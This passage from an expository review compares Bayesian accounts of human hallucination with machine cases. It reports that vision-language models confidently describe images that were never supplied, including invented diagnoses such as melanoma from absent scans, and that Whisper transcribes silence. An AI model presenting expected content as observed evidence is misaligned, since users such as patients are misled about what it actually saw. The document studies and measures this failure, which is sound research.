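An observer's confidence can help identify which precision is wrong, because the precisions of the prior and the senses add up to the precision of the posterior. The two miscalibrated observers who placed the car at 22 metres both gave the prior 80% of the weight. The first took the posterior variance to be 0.8, so the total precision was 1/0.8 = 1.25, with 1.0 from the prior and 0.25 from the senses. The second took it to be 3.2, so the total was only 0.31, with 0.25 from the prior and 0.06 from the senses. The true precisions were both 0.25, so the first observer inflated the prior and the second discounted the senses.

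This calculation assumes that people report their uncertainty accurately. Someone who habitually picks the top of a confidence scale will seem to have both a precise prior and precise senses, so the same ambiguity remains. Powers and colleagues' finding that voice-hearers were more confident in their false reports is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence.

Another remedy is to measure one of the two quantities separately. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports attempts to recover both the prior uncertainty and the sensory noise of simulated observers from their behaviour. The two estimates were strongly correlated, so a range of combinations explained the data about equally well. Fixing either quantity at its true value made the recovery considerably more accurate. With human participants, this means measuring sensory noise before the main experiment.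 However, this measures the true reliability of the senses, which a person may still misjudge.

### Simulations that combine a strong prior with discounted senses

Hallucinations may not come from a single fault. In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018), Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues simulated a listener that takes turns in a conversation and sometimes infers a voice during silence. At each step, the listener infers whether it is hearing a voice, whether it is speaking, and which *policy*, or sequence of listening and speaking, it is following. The prior comes from the policy, so when the listener infers that it is now listening to its partner, it gives a high prior probability to a voice.

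The researchers varied the program's estimate of how reliably sound indicates a voice, without changing the sounds. When this estimated sensory precision was 0.7, the program correctly distinguished sound from silence. At 0.525 its inferences during the silences became uncertain, and at 0.3 it inferred a voice during the silences with high confidence.

The researchers then made the program more confident in its policies. This produced an additional false voice when sensory precision was 0.525, but none when it was 0.7. In a third simulation, the program had six policies to choose from and inferred no false voices even at the lowest sensory precision. After the researchers deleted the policy that best explained the conversation, the program inferred a voice in silence, but again only when sensory precision was low. Low sensory precision was therefore necessary for false voices in all of these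 simulations, but was not enough by itself.

The log-odds sum shows why the combination is effective. Suppose the prior odds of a voice are 9 to 1, and silence is 100 times as likely without a voice as with one. A calibrated listener gives a voice a probability of 8%. The effect of changing the prior, the weight on the evidence, or both is:

| Prior odds of a voice | Weight on the silence | Probability of a voice |
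|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 9 to 1 | ½ | 47% |
| 99 to 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 99 to 1 | ½ | 91% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 | 91% |

A moderately strong prior and moderately reduced sensory precision together produce a convincing voice, while either alone leaves the listener undecided. But the last row shows that an extreme enough prior can produce one without reduced sensory precision. The finding that low sensory precision is necessary therefore depends on how strong the simulated priors were, and does not follow from Bayes' rule in general.

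In a follow-up, *Hallucinations both in and out of context* (2019), Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues gave the program words from the song "It's a small world after all!" as auditory input. When the program had low sensory precision but correct beliefs about the order of the words, it inferred absent words that fitted the song. When it had low sensory precision and wrong beliefs about the order, the absent words it inferred were jumbled. When sensory precision was intact, wrong beliefs about the order produced no false words. The researchers compare this case to people in the early stages of psychosis, who may have strange beliefs before they hallucinate.

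This could explain why clinical voices are often unrelated to the situation, unlike the tones in conditioning experiments. However, the simulations show only that such a mechanism could work. *Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment* (2021) notes that the program does not learn from one trial to the next, covers only conversation, and models one of several possible routes to hallucination.

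### Weak priors and the hierarchical reply

Much of the evidence on schizophrenia suggests that priors have too little influence. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, call this the "canonical" account, in which priors are too imprecise, sensory signals are too precise, or both. For example, people with schizophrenia are less susceptible to some visual illusions. Most people see the inside of a hollow mask as a normal face because they strongly expect faces to stick out, but patients more often see that it is hollow. Patients are also worse than other people at smoothly following a moving target with their eyes, where prediction helps, but better at tracking unpredictable changes in its motion.

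A similar pattern appears in people without a diagnosis. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* (2023) reports that people with more psychotic-like experiences relied more on sensory information, although they were less certain about both the prior and the sensory information. Less certainty about the prior could explain this, but the study could not rule out that relying more on the senses made people less certain about the prior.

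One proposal is that a weak prior can make someone hear a voice. On this account, the brain normally predicts the effects of its own actions, including silent speech, and dampens its response to them. If the prediction is too weak, a person's inner speech stands out and seems to come from someone else. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, describes evidence that inner speech is involved. The speech muscles are active while people hear voices, and keeping those muscles occupied tends to inhibit the voices. Benrimoh and colleagues object that many voices are unlike a person's own thoughts, since the voices may have their own personalities, hold conversations and address the hearer as "you".

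The two accounts make opposite predictions about people who hallucinate. People with weak priors should resist illusions and their brains should respond too strongly to predictable sensations, whereas people with strong priors should lean towards what they expect, especially when the input is poor. Sterzer and colleagues cite support for both. In one study, patients with more severe hallucinations failed to dampen predictable signals in the part of the cortex that handles touch. In another, those with more severe hallucinations gave more weight to prior beliefs when judging sounds, and amphetamine, which releases dopamine, could induce the same bias.

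The usual reply is that both accounts are right, but about different levels of the brain's hierarchy. Low-level priors, such as the expectation that faces stick out, may be imprecise, which leaves perception uncertain. The brain may compensate by relying more on high-level priors about meaning, such as the expectation that someone is speaking. For hallucinated voices, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that the raw sounds are vivid but their content is hard to make out, so beliefs about the conversation determine what the person hears.

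This is plausible, but it makes the identifiability problem worse. Researchers must estimate a precision for every additional level, yet a single judgement gives them no more information than before. If they decide which level a task involves only after seeing the result, they can attribute any resistance to expectation to a weak low-level prior and any influence of expectation to a strong high-level one. This could easily happen with the conditioned tones, since a tone is a simple sensation but its association with a checkerboard is learned. Sterzer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that perceptual and conceptual processing are hard to distinguish.

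Researchers could test this reply by classifying the tasks in advance and giving them to the same people. If high-level priors compensate for weak low-level ones, the people with the weakest low-level priors should tend to have the strongest high-level priors. Sterzer and colleagues propose another test, based on the hypothesis that delusions are associated with weak low-level priors and hallucinations with strong high-level ones.

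The image experiments in *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs* come close to this second test. According to Sterzer and colleagues, people prone to hallucination relied more on prior knowledge for both the gist and the details of an image, while people prone to delusions relied on it less for details. This fits the idea that the use of priors differs between symptoms better than the idea that everyone with psychotic experiences has weak low-level priors. It also counts against the claim that hallucination itself requires weak priors about detail. However, the participants had no diagnosis, so the result may not apply to patients.

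Katagiri, Tagata and colleagues (2026) still use the hierarchical reply in *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events*, where they present it as a source of testable hypotheses. Crippen (2026), in *Errors or Adaptations?*, is more sceptical of predictive processing in psychiatry generally. He argues that the theory becomes harder to falsify if disorders can come from both accurate and inaccurate predictive models, and if those models can be either causes or consequences.

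### Comparing mechanisms by the same criteria

One way to keep a theory from explaining everything is to turn each version into a program and check which behaviour it produces. Buck, Iigaya and Horga did this in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025). Horga had also co-written *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, which set out the strong-prior account.

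Their simulated observer decides on each trial whether a signal is present. It adds the log-odds of its expectation, the sensory evidence and the expected reward for answering "yes". It then receives feedback and updates its expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (feedback − belief)

The feedback is 1 if there was a signal and 0 if there was not. The belief is the probability the observer assigned to a signal on that trial, and α is the learning rate. The observer learns about rewards in a similar way, with a separate learning rate.

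The researchers considered only changes to this observer that might result from excess dopamine in the striatum, deep in the brain. They did so because drugs that increase dopamine can cause psychotic symptoms and drugs that block it can relieve them. A change also had to reproduce two common findings, that people who hallucinate report more signals and that they are more confident in their false alarms.

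| Change to the observer | More reports of a signal | More confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | No | Yes |
| Faster learning, sensory or reward | No | Yes |
| Slower learning, sensory or reward | No | No |
| Initial bias with slower learning, sensory or reward | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more from signals than from their absence | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more from rewards than from their absence | No | Yes |
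| Learning faster when a signal is present and rewarded | Yes | Yes |

The researchers used slow learning as the analogue of a strong prior, because an observer with a low learning rate holds on to old beliefs despite new evidence. Slow learning failed both tests. The update rule suggests that this is because slow learning favours "yes" only if the observer already leans that way. An observer who starts by thinking that signals and noise are equally likely, and then learns slowly, will go on thinking so.

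This analogue differs from the strong prior of the conditioning experiments, where ν sets the weight given to expectation within a single trial. None of the candidates in the table changes that weight. Adding one that does would probably make no difference for an observer who starts out neutral, because the logarithm of even odds is zero, and multiplying it by a larger weight still gives zero. In a task where half the trials contain a signal, either kind of strong prior needs an initial bias towards hearing a signal.

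An observer who learns normally should lose an initial bias. Suppose an observer begins with an expectation of 0.7, signals are present on half the trials, and the sounds are too poor to be informative. At a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation falls on average to 0.52 after 20 trials. Yet patients who hallucinate still report more signals in tasks where the true rate stays at one half. Buck and colleagues therefore combine the initial bias with slow learning. At a learning rate of 0.005, the average expectation in this example is still 0.68 after 20 trials and 0.62 after 100.

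Slow learning may be unnecessary to explain why a bias persists if people receive no feedback, because they can then learn only from their own impressions, which the bias has already affected. The simulated observer, however, receives the correct answer after every trial. How quickly a bias should disappear in a real experiment depends on what participants learn about their mistakes.

The comparison also matters for accounts based on poor sensory evidence, because noisier senses made false alarms more confident but did not increase the tendency to report a signal. However, no candidate combines noise with an initial bias, so the comparison tested nothing close to the combination in Benrimoh and colleagues' simulations.

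The comparison does not support the simplest version of *aberrant salience* either. This is the theory that excess dopamine makes irrelevant events seem important. The researchers modelled the simplest version as learning too much from unexpected rewards, which did not increase reports of a signal. A version in which rewards and sensory signals interact passed the test.

Several mechanisms therefore remain possible, and Buck and colleagues could not reliably recover the relevant parameters from simulated data on a standard detection task. They propose a task that varies the frequency of signals and the reward for saying "yes" independently, which should make the remaining mechanisms produce different behavior. For instance, an initial bias fades with enough feedback, but an observer who learns twice as much from signals as from their absence acquires a bias during the task. If the sounds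 were uninformative and signals occurred on half of trials, that observer would come to expect a signal on about two-thirds of them.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

The theory of *circular inference* attributes false perceptions to signals that loop through the brain. The brain sends expectations down its hierarchy and sensory information up, and inhibition normally stops either from returning to where it started. If inhibition fails, the brain may count the same information repeatedly. In a *descending loop*, an expectation travels down and comes back as though it were sensory evidence, so people see what they expect. In an *ascending loop*, sensory evidence travels up and comes back as though it were a prior, which leads people to form expectations from what they are already seeing.

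A simplified example shows how an ascending loop could make someone hear a voice that isn't there without strongly expecting one. Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 1 against a voice, and a faint noise is twice as likely if there is a voice. Counting the noise once gives a 40% probability of a voice. If the brain counts it three times, the Bayes factor rises from 2 to 8 and the probability to 73%, so the listener becomes fairly sure there is a voice even though the prior was against it.

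Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, varied the strength of both prior information and sensory evidence, and asked patients and controls how confident they were in their choices. Ordinary Bayesian inference did not explain either group's answers, and a model with loops fitted better. Ascending loops were stronger in patients, especially those with more severe positive symptoms, which include hallucinations and delusions. Descending loops, which more closely resemble strong priors, were associated with negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation.

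This is evidence against a simple strong-prior account of psychosis, but it is less direct for hallucinations because psychosis also includes delusions. The ascending loop has difficulties too, because in the simplified sum it amplifies evidence against a voice as much as evidence for one. This would make people overconfident in general, but would not by itself explain why those who hallucinate lean towards "yes" in detection tasks.

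According to *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (2014), ascending loops should make people less susceptible to illusions, and descending loops should make them more susceptible. Many patients are less susceptible, which is consistent with both ascending loops and weak priors. Some circularity may also be normal, since *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* (2020) uses weak descending loops to explain how healthy people perceive ambiguous images.

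Ascending and descending loops may both produce hallucinations, but perhaps of different types. *Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2020) links ascending loops to hallucinations in a single sense, such as hearing voices, and descending loops to the multisensory experiences that psychedelic drugs can cause, though it describes the second link as purely theoretical.

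### Hallucination after loss of sight

In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see things that are not there, such as faces, figures, animals or patterns. They have no psychiatric illness that would explain this, and they generally know the images are not real. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) cites a pooled estimate that the condition affects about one in five people with significant visual impairment.

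Charles Bonnet syndrome matters to the dispute because the sensory input is poor and there is no obvious reason to think the person's priors were abnormal beforehand. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that their combination of faults may not fit such cases. But a loss of sensory precision doesn't fully explain them either. With no usable sensory input, a calibrated observer would return to the prior, including its uncertainty, whereas people with the syndrome often see clear, detailed images.

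The main alternative is that neurons deprived of input become more excitable. In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) built the first computational model of this process using a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Their network has one layer of units for the image and three above it. Each unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the units it is connected to. Training adjusts the connections until the network can generate images like those it was trained on. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on simple shapes, and recorded how active each unit normally was.

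They then replaced the images with a blank input. Activity fell, and each unit gradually became more excitable until its average activity returned to normal:

change in excitability = rate × (normal activity − current activity)

At first the network represented nothing, but then its upper layers suddenly began to represent digits or shapes, even though the input was still blank and the connections had not changed. The delay resembles the hours or days that can pass between sudden loss of sight and the first hallucinations. It is also broadly consistent with an experiment that *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes. Thirteen sighted people wore blindfolds for five days, and ten had visual hallucinations, most of them starting within the first 24 hours.

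When the damage was less severe, with 65% of the pixels blacked out, the same adjustment restored most of the network's ability to recognise the images. When the researchers blanked only the top half of the input, false shapes appeared only there, much as some patients hallucinate only in the damaged part of their visual field. After a long period with a single unchanging picture, the network began to represent other shapes instead. Modestly strengthening the signals from the input made it represent the real picture again.

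The model also suggests how poor input could lead to detailed images. The network settles on one digit for a while and later on another. Its uncertainty appears as changes in the digit over time, so each image can be sharp even when the input gives no information about which digit to represent.

Making a unit in this network more excitable has the same effect as raising the prior for the feature it represents, because excitability adds directly to the log-odds that the unit switches on, whatever the input. Reichert and colleagues accept that, at a high level, one could describe the syndrome as priors that are too strong. Their model adds that the prior grows because the evidence has disappeared.

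Altieri and Battaglini argue that overexcitability alone cannot explain Charles Bonnet syndrome, and favour an account that includes precision. Most people who lose their sight do not develop the syndrome, and those who develop it hallucinate only some of the time. Brain scans taken when patients were not hallucinating showed no consistent difference in the main excitatory and inhibitory neurotransmitters, and one study found that parts of the visual cortex responded more weakly to images.

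The evidence from magnetic stimulation is less clear than Altieri and Battaglini's argument suggests. Stimulating the visual cortex can make people see flashes, and the amount of stimulation needed varied more among patients than among controls. Altieri and Battaglini interpret this variation as unstable excitability. But patients with more severe hallucinations needed less stimulation, as one would expect if greater excitability made hallucinations worse.

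Excitability and precision may also act together. Hallucinations in the syndrome are more common when people are drowsy, and Reichert and colleagues reproduced this by temporarily weakening the signals coming up from the input relative to those coming down. A smaller change in excitability was then enough to produce false images. Slow changes in excitability could make hallucinations possible, and faster changes in the weight on sensory signals could determine when they occur.

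Altieri and Battaglini note that researchers have done little to test the precision account directly in these patients. One test, based on the log-odds sum, would be to show patients faint images of varying strength. Greater excitability should add roughly the same amount to the log-odds of reporting an image at every strength, including zero. A lower weight on sensory signals should make reports depend less on the strength of the image. Poor eyesight also weakens this dependence, so the test would need a comparison group with equally impaired sight but no hallucinations.

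## What models answer when the evidence is removed

A VLM that receives no image can still answer from its prior, like the observer in total fog. Such an answer is a mistake only when the model presents expected content as visible in the picture.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour in *Mirage*. They define a mirage as an answer that describes a nonexistent image without expressing uncertainty, mentioning that the image is missing, or calling the case hypothetical. They distinguish it from the more familiar error of adding a wrong detail to a real image.

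### Questions about missing pictures

To measure how often models produce mirages, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures, and sent models the questions without any pictures. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates, handwriting and circuit diagrams. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The only instruction the researchers added was "Answer based on the image", which they used only for questions that could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

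GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty:

mirage rate = 100% − percentage of responses that do either

The models had average mirage rates above 60%. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable at the end of 2025. The judge checked whether a model admitted that the image was missing, not whether it described one, so a confident answer that never refers to a picture would also count as a mirage. But the paper's examples contain plenty of visual detail. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro said there were 98 people. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the appropriate cell structures.

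Mirage rates depended heavily on the prompt. Many evaluations instruct the model to act as a helpful vision-language assistant and base its statements on the visual evidence. With this instruction, most models had rates between 90 and 100%. The instruction implies that there is an image, although it could also draw attention to the fact that the image is missing.

A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Without that line, the companies' consumer chat interfaces acknowledged missing images more often than their programming interfaces did, but the rates were similar when it was included.

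When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it reported results on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 only 9%. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 attempted an answer in 34.3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 88.8%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to strict formatting rules such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that a chart is missing. Formatting does not explain all of it, because under more lenient rules GPT-5.2 still attempted 54%, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1.

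Some newer measurements cover blank and unrelated images too. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on questions from ten fields. They paired each question with its proper image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black rectangle. Their mirage rate is the percentage of all these pairs in which the model answered from an unsuitable image. Since a quarter of the images are suitable, the rate cannot exceed 75%, and dividing by 0.75 gives the rate among unsuitable images alone:

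| Model | Published mirage rate | Rate among unsuitable images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.9% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% |

Comparable rates for still newer models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, do not seem to be public.

These figures may be too high, because the judge checked only for uncertainty. A model that said the picture showed something else might have counted as producing a mirage. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, avoided this by giving their judge a caption of the image the model received. Responses that correctly described an unrelated image, or pointed out the problem with the image, did not count as mirages. Even so, the ten open-weight models they tested had mirage rates between 45% and 88% on blank and wrong images before any special training.

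### Diagnoses from absent scans

Asadi and colleagues also examined what the mirages contained. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Every prompt stated that an image was attached, but none was.

"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment. If an upload failed in a real clinic, such a diagnosis could send a healthy person for urgent care.

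The skew towards disease does not necessarily mean the model misused its prior. People who ask for a "final diagnosis" of their own scan are more likely than average to be ill. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy. If so, the model's prior would resemble published cases, which are more alarming than the ones most doctors see.

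The model's stated certainty is harder to defend. Over 200 runs it gave many different diagnoses, so its probability distribution over answers was wide. Yet a single response typically named one disease and described the matching signs. As in Reichert and colleagues' simulation of Charles Bonnet syndrome, the uncertainty appears only as variation between results, so a user who asks once can't see it.

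### High scores without images

Many of these invented descriptions accompany correct answers. To measure how much of a model's performance survives without images, Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score* for each model and benchmark (a standard set of test questions):

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. Three of the benchmarks covered general academic and video questions, and the other three covered radiology, microscopy and medicine. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

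The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them, getting about 50% right. Its mirage score is then 50/80, or 62.5%, by chance alone. One of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes/no questions, and the prompts for several others required the model to select exactly one option.

For three benchmarks, the researchers published how many questions each model answered correctly without images, which they used to filter out questions that do not require vision. With these counts, the mirage score can be corrected for chance. Each cell in the table shows the mirage score, followed by the score after subtracting the chance level from both accuracies used to compute it. The correction assumes a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

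| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 71%, corrected 57% | 71%, corrected 57% | 47%, corrected 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 67%, corrected 52% | 75%, corrected 64% | 49%, corrected 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63%, corrected 45% | 73%, corrected 57% | 55%, corrected 35% |

After the correction, two of the models still keep about half of their above-chance accuracy without images. Gemini 3 Pro depends on images much more. By its counts, it gained more from images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM than it scored without them, which conflicts with the paper's statement that the reverse was true for every model. The filtering runs may have differed from those behind the main results.

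The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training probably didn't include the test questions.

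This shows that the wording and structure of the questions reveal a lot about the answers. It does not show that the VLMs or the radiologists relied on those clues, since the small model had 100,000 examples to learn this benchmark's patterns from.

### Why an answer without an image can be correct

The text of a question may contain clues to the answer. For example, a patient's age and symptoms may make one of the offered diagnoses the most likely. The model's training data may also have included the test item, because most benchmarks are public. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something specific to those datasets. The model may also have learned the relevant fact, such as the colour of a banana, from other training data.

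Across the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the gain in accuracy from supplying the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image, although some of those answers must be luck because all five models attempted each question.

Accuracy without images and the mirage rate measure different things and can change independently. Suppose two models are asked the color of a banana in a missing photograph. One responds, "I can't see a picture, but bananas are usually yellow." This answer is probably correct and is not a mirage. The other describes a ripe yellow banana on a kitchen table. It is equally accurate about the color, but every such response is a mirage. Accuracy depends on how good the model's prior is, while the mirage rate depends on whether its responses disclose that they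 rely on the prior alone. Ordinary training on images and answers does little to encourage that disclosure.

A model could also ignore an image that is present, which is harder to detect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to label those that may not depend on it. It treats the label as a proxy, because one response is not enough to determine what produced it. Matching responses don't establish that the model ignored the image, since a model that examines a photograph of a yellow banana should name the same color as one that only guesses.

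### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues then compared two ways of withholding the image from GPT-5.1. They either removed it silently or told the model that it had been removed and to give its best guess from its knowledge, with a reason.

A calibrated observer who already knows there is no image should give the same answer with or without this notice. The question and options are the same, and there is no visual evidence in either case, so the answer can depend only on the prior. But GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the notice on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If the two prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

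Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text of the question when told to guess. When it proceeds as if there were an image, they suggest, it also draws on subtler patterns in how such questions and their answers go together. This is possible, but besides informing the model about the image, the notice asked for a written reason and directed the model towards its general knowledge, either of which could affect accuracy. The researchers compared the two prompts on only one model and did not examine its internal activations.

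Whatever the cause, the result makes it harder to use a text-only margin to measure the prior. Two researchers who withhold the same image but word the request differently may measure different priors for the same model. Benchmark designers who look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess will also miss some.

### Removing only the part that matters

Most real images fall between perfect and missing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on images degraded step by step. In their main benchmark, POPE, models answer whether a particular object is in a photograph. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest.

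With no image, the models answered 50 to 57% of the questions correctly, so the text of these questions contains almost no clues to the answers. With images, they scored between 94 and 98%. Blacking out three quarters of each image reduced accuracy only to between 76 and 81%. Mixing the image with heavy random noise (75% noise, 25% image) reduced it more, to between 54 and 75%.

In another test, the researchers deleted three quarters of the image tokens before passing the rest to the language model, and two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy. The small drop is less surprising given that the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the image by that stage, so the remaining tokens may describe some of what is missing. Photographs are also redundant, so a person who sees a quarter of a kitchen can often tell that it contains a sink.

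Lan and colleagues therefore also removed just the object in question. They used only photographs that did contain it, and recorded how often the models still said "yes":

| Change to the photograph | "Yes" answers, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Object's own pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
| Whole rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced by an unrelated one | 27–63% |

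Not all of these answers are errors. Blacking out a baseball glove pixel by pixel leaves a glove-shaped hole at the end of a player's arm, which is good evidence for a glove. A black rectangle hides the outline, but the glove could still be behind it. Replacing the object is a fairer test, because "no" is then the correct answer. The best of the six models in that test still said "yes" in 27% of cases, and the worst in 63%. These errors are prior override, although the prior does not come from the text.

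Lan and colleagues also measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Without an image, these were close to zero, so the question alone did not favour "yes". When the researchers removed or replaced the object, the log-odds fell but remained clearly above the no-image level. The rest of the scene must have kept them higher. A baseball field makes a glove likely, and the models gave too little weight to the patch of the image that showed something else.

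The researchers also let the models answer "unknown". When there was no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. With heavy noise, however, Gemma 3 12B chose it for 78% of images and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for 81%. These two models also had the lowest accuracy on noisy images when they had to say "yes" or "no", so their "unknown" answers coincided with a real loss of evidence.

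The same two models never answered "unknown" when the image was missing, even though the evidence was weakest then. One possible explanation is that a noisy image gives the language model tokens that may indicate a problem, while a missing image gives it none.

### Estimating sizes from a photograph

In some tasks, relying on a prior is the right strategy. A single photograph does not determine an object's size, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. An observer has to use other knowledge, such as the usual size of a microwave. Meivar, Perek and colleagues chose size estimation for this reason in *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true value.

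They photographed 70 cluttered everyday scenes and measured 331 dimensions with a tape measure. They also took 10,482 measurements from Objectron, an existing collection of simpler images that each centre on one object.

| | Everyday scenes | Objectron |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with the photographs | 39.3% | not tested |
| ChatGPT 5.5, question only | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with the photographs | 30.8% | 43.6% |
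| Qwen3-VL-235B, with the photographs | 30.8% | 38.9% |

None of the 12 open-weight VLMs matched ChatGPT's text-only accuracy on the everyday scenes, although the two Qwen models in the table did better on Objectron. This does not show that the photographs were useless to the VLMs, because ChatGPT is a different model and may know more about the sizes of things. Its lead over the best VLMs is also only about 20 correct answers on 331 questions. But the result does show that knowledge of categories can produce many correct answers on a task that seems to require vision.

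Meivar and colleagues then greyed out everything in the photograph except one object. Eight of the 12 models were reliably less accurate when the visible object was not the one in the question than when it was. The largest drop was 20 percentage points, in Qwen3-VL-235B. These models evidently used the visible object even when it was irrelevant, and might have been more accurate if they had ignored the picture and relied on the name of the object in the question.

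This seems to contradict Lan and colleagues' finding that models gave too little weight to a replaced object. One difference is that Lan and colleagues kept the original scene, which still supported the expected answer, while Meivar and colleagues removed it. If that explains the discrepancy, a model can give too much weight to one part of an image and too little to another.

### Words transcribed from silence and noise

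Tests of speech recognisers are the closest machine parallel to the experiments in which people listened for tones or voices in noise. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes text one token at a time, much as a VLM does. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so *Calm-Whisper* (2025) measures the percentage of such recordings for which the recogniser writes any text. Researchers usually call this text a hallucination, but "ungrounded transcript" avoids confusion with human percepts.

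*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) applied Whisper to 301,317 recordings without speech, including several thousand of pure noise or silence. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) report in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the large-v3 version produced ungrounded transcripts for 40.3% of inputs in that study. Many were stock phrases, such as acknowledgements and the closing lines of subtitles. These phrases probably come from Whisper's training text, since the sounds could hardly have suggested them.

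In their own tests, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that large-v3 wrote text for 44% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds and 76% in a collection of city noises. The small version made this error less often, on 24% and 12% of the clips.

Unlike a standard VLM, Whisper explicitly estimates whether there is any signal. Its decoder calculates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and Whisper discards the transcript if this exceeds 0.6. All the rates above for large-v3 and the small version in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests are for transcripts that passed this filter. An estimate of whether evidence is missing is therefore of little use if it is unreliable.

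More general audio models, which answer questions about sound, can make the same mistake. *MECAT* (2025) gives several models' responses to two silent segments. For one segment, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Two segments are too few to estimate a rate, but the invented sentence resembles the mirages that VLMs produce.

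Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tried to correct Whisper without retraining it. They compared the decoder's activations on noises that led to ungrounded transcripts with those on noises that Whisper correctly rejected, and identified the directions in which the two differed most. They then removed those components from the activations while Whisper was running. They tested two versions of the method, one that changes the activations for every recording, and one that does so only when Whisper already assigns at least a 5% probability to there being no speech:

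| Correction to large-v3 | Environmental sounds given a transcript | Real speech wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Only when speech is in doubt | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| For every recording | 1.5% | 9.7% |

Signal detection theory can describe this trade-off if a transcript of real speech counts as a hit and a transcript of noise as a false alarm. The calculation below is not in the paper, and it combines results from separate collections of speech and noise. Sensitivity is the same for both versions (d′ = 3.5), but the criterion rises from −0.35 when the correction applies to doubtful recordings to +0.44 when it applies to all of them. Correcting every recording therefore makes Whisper less likely to produce a transcript, but no better at telling speech from noise.

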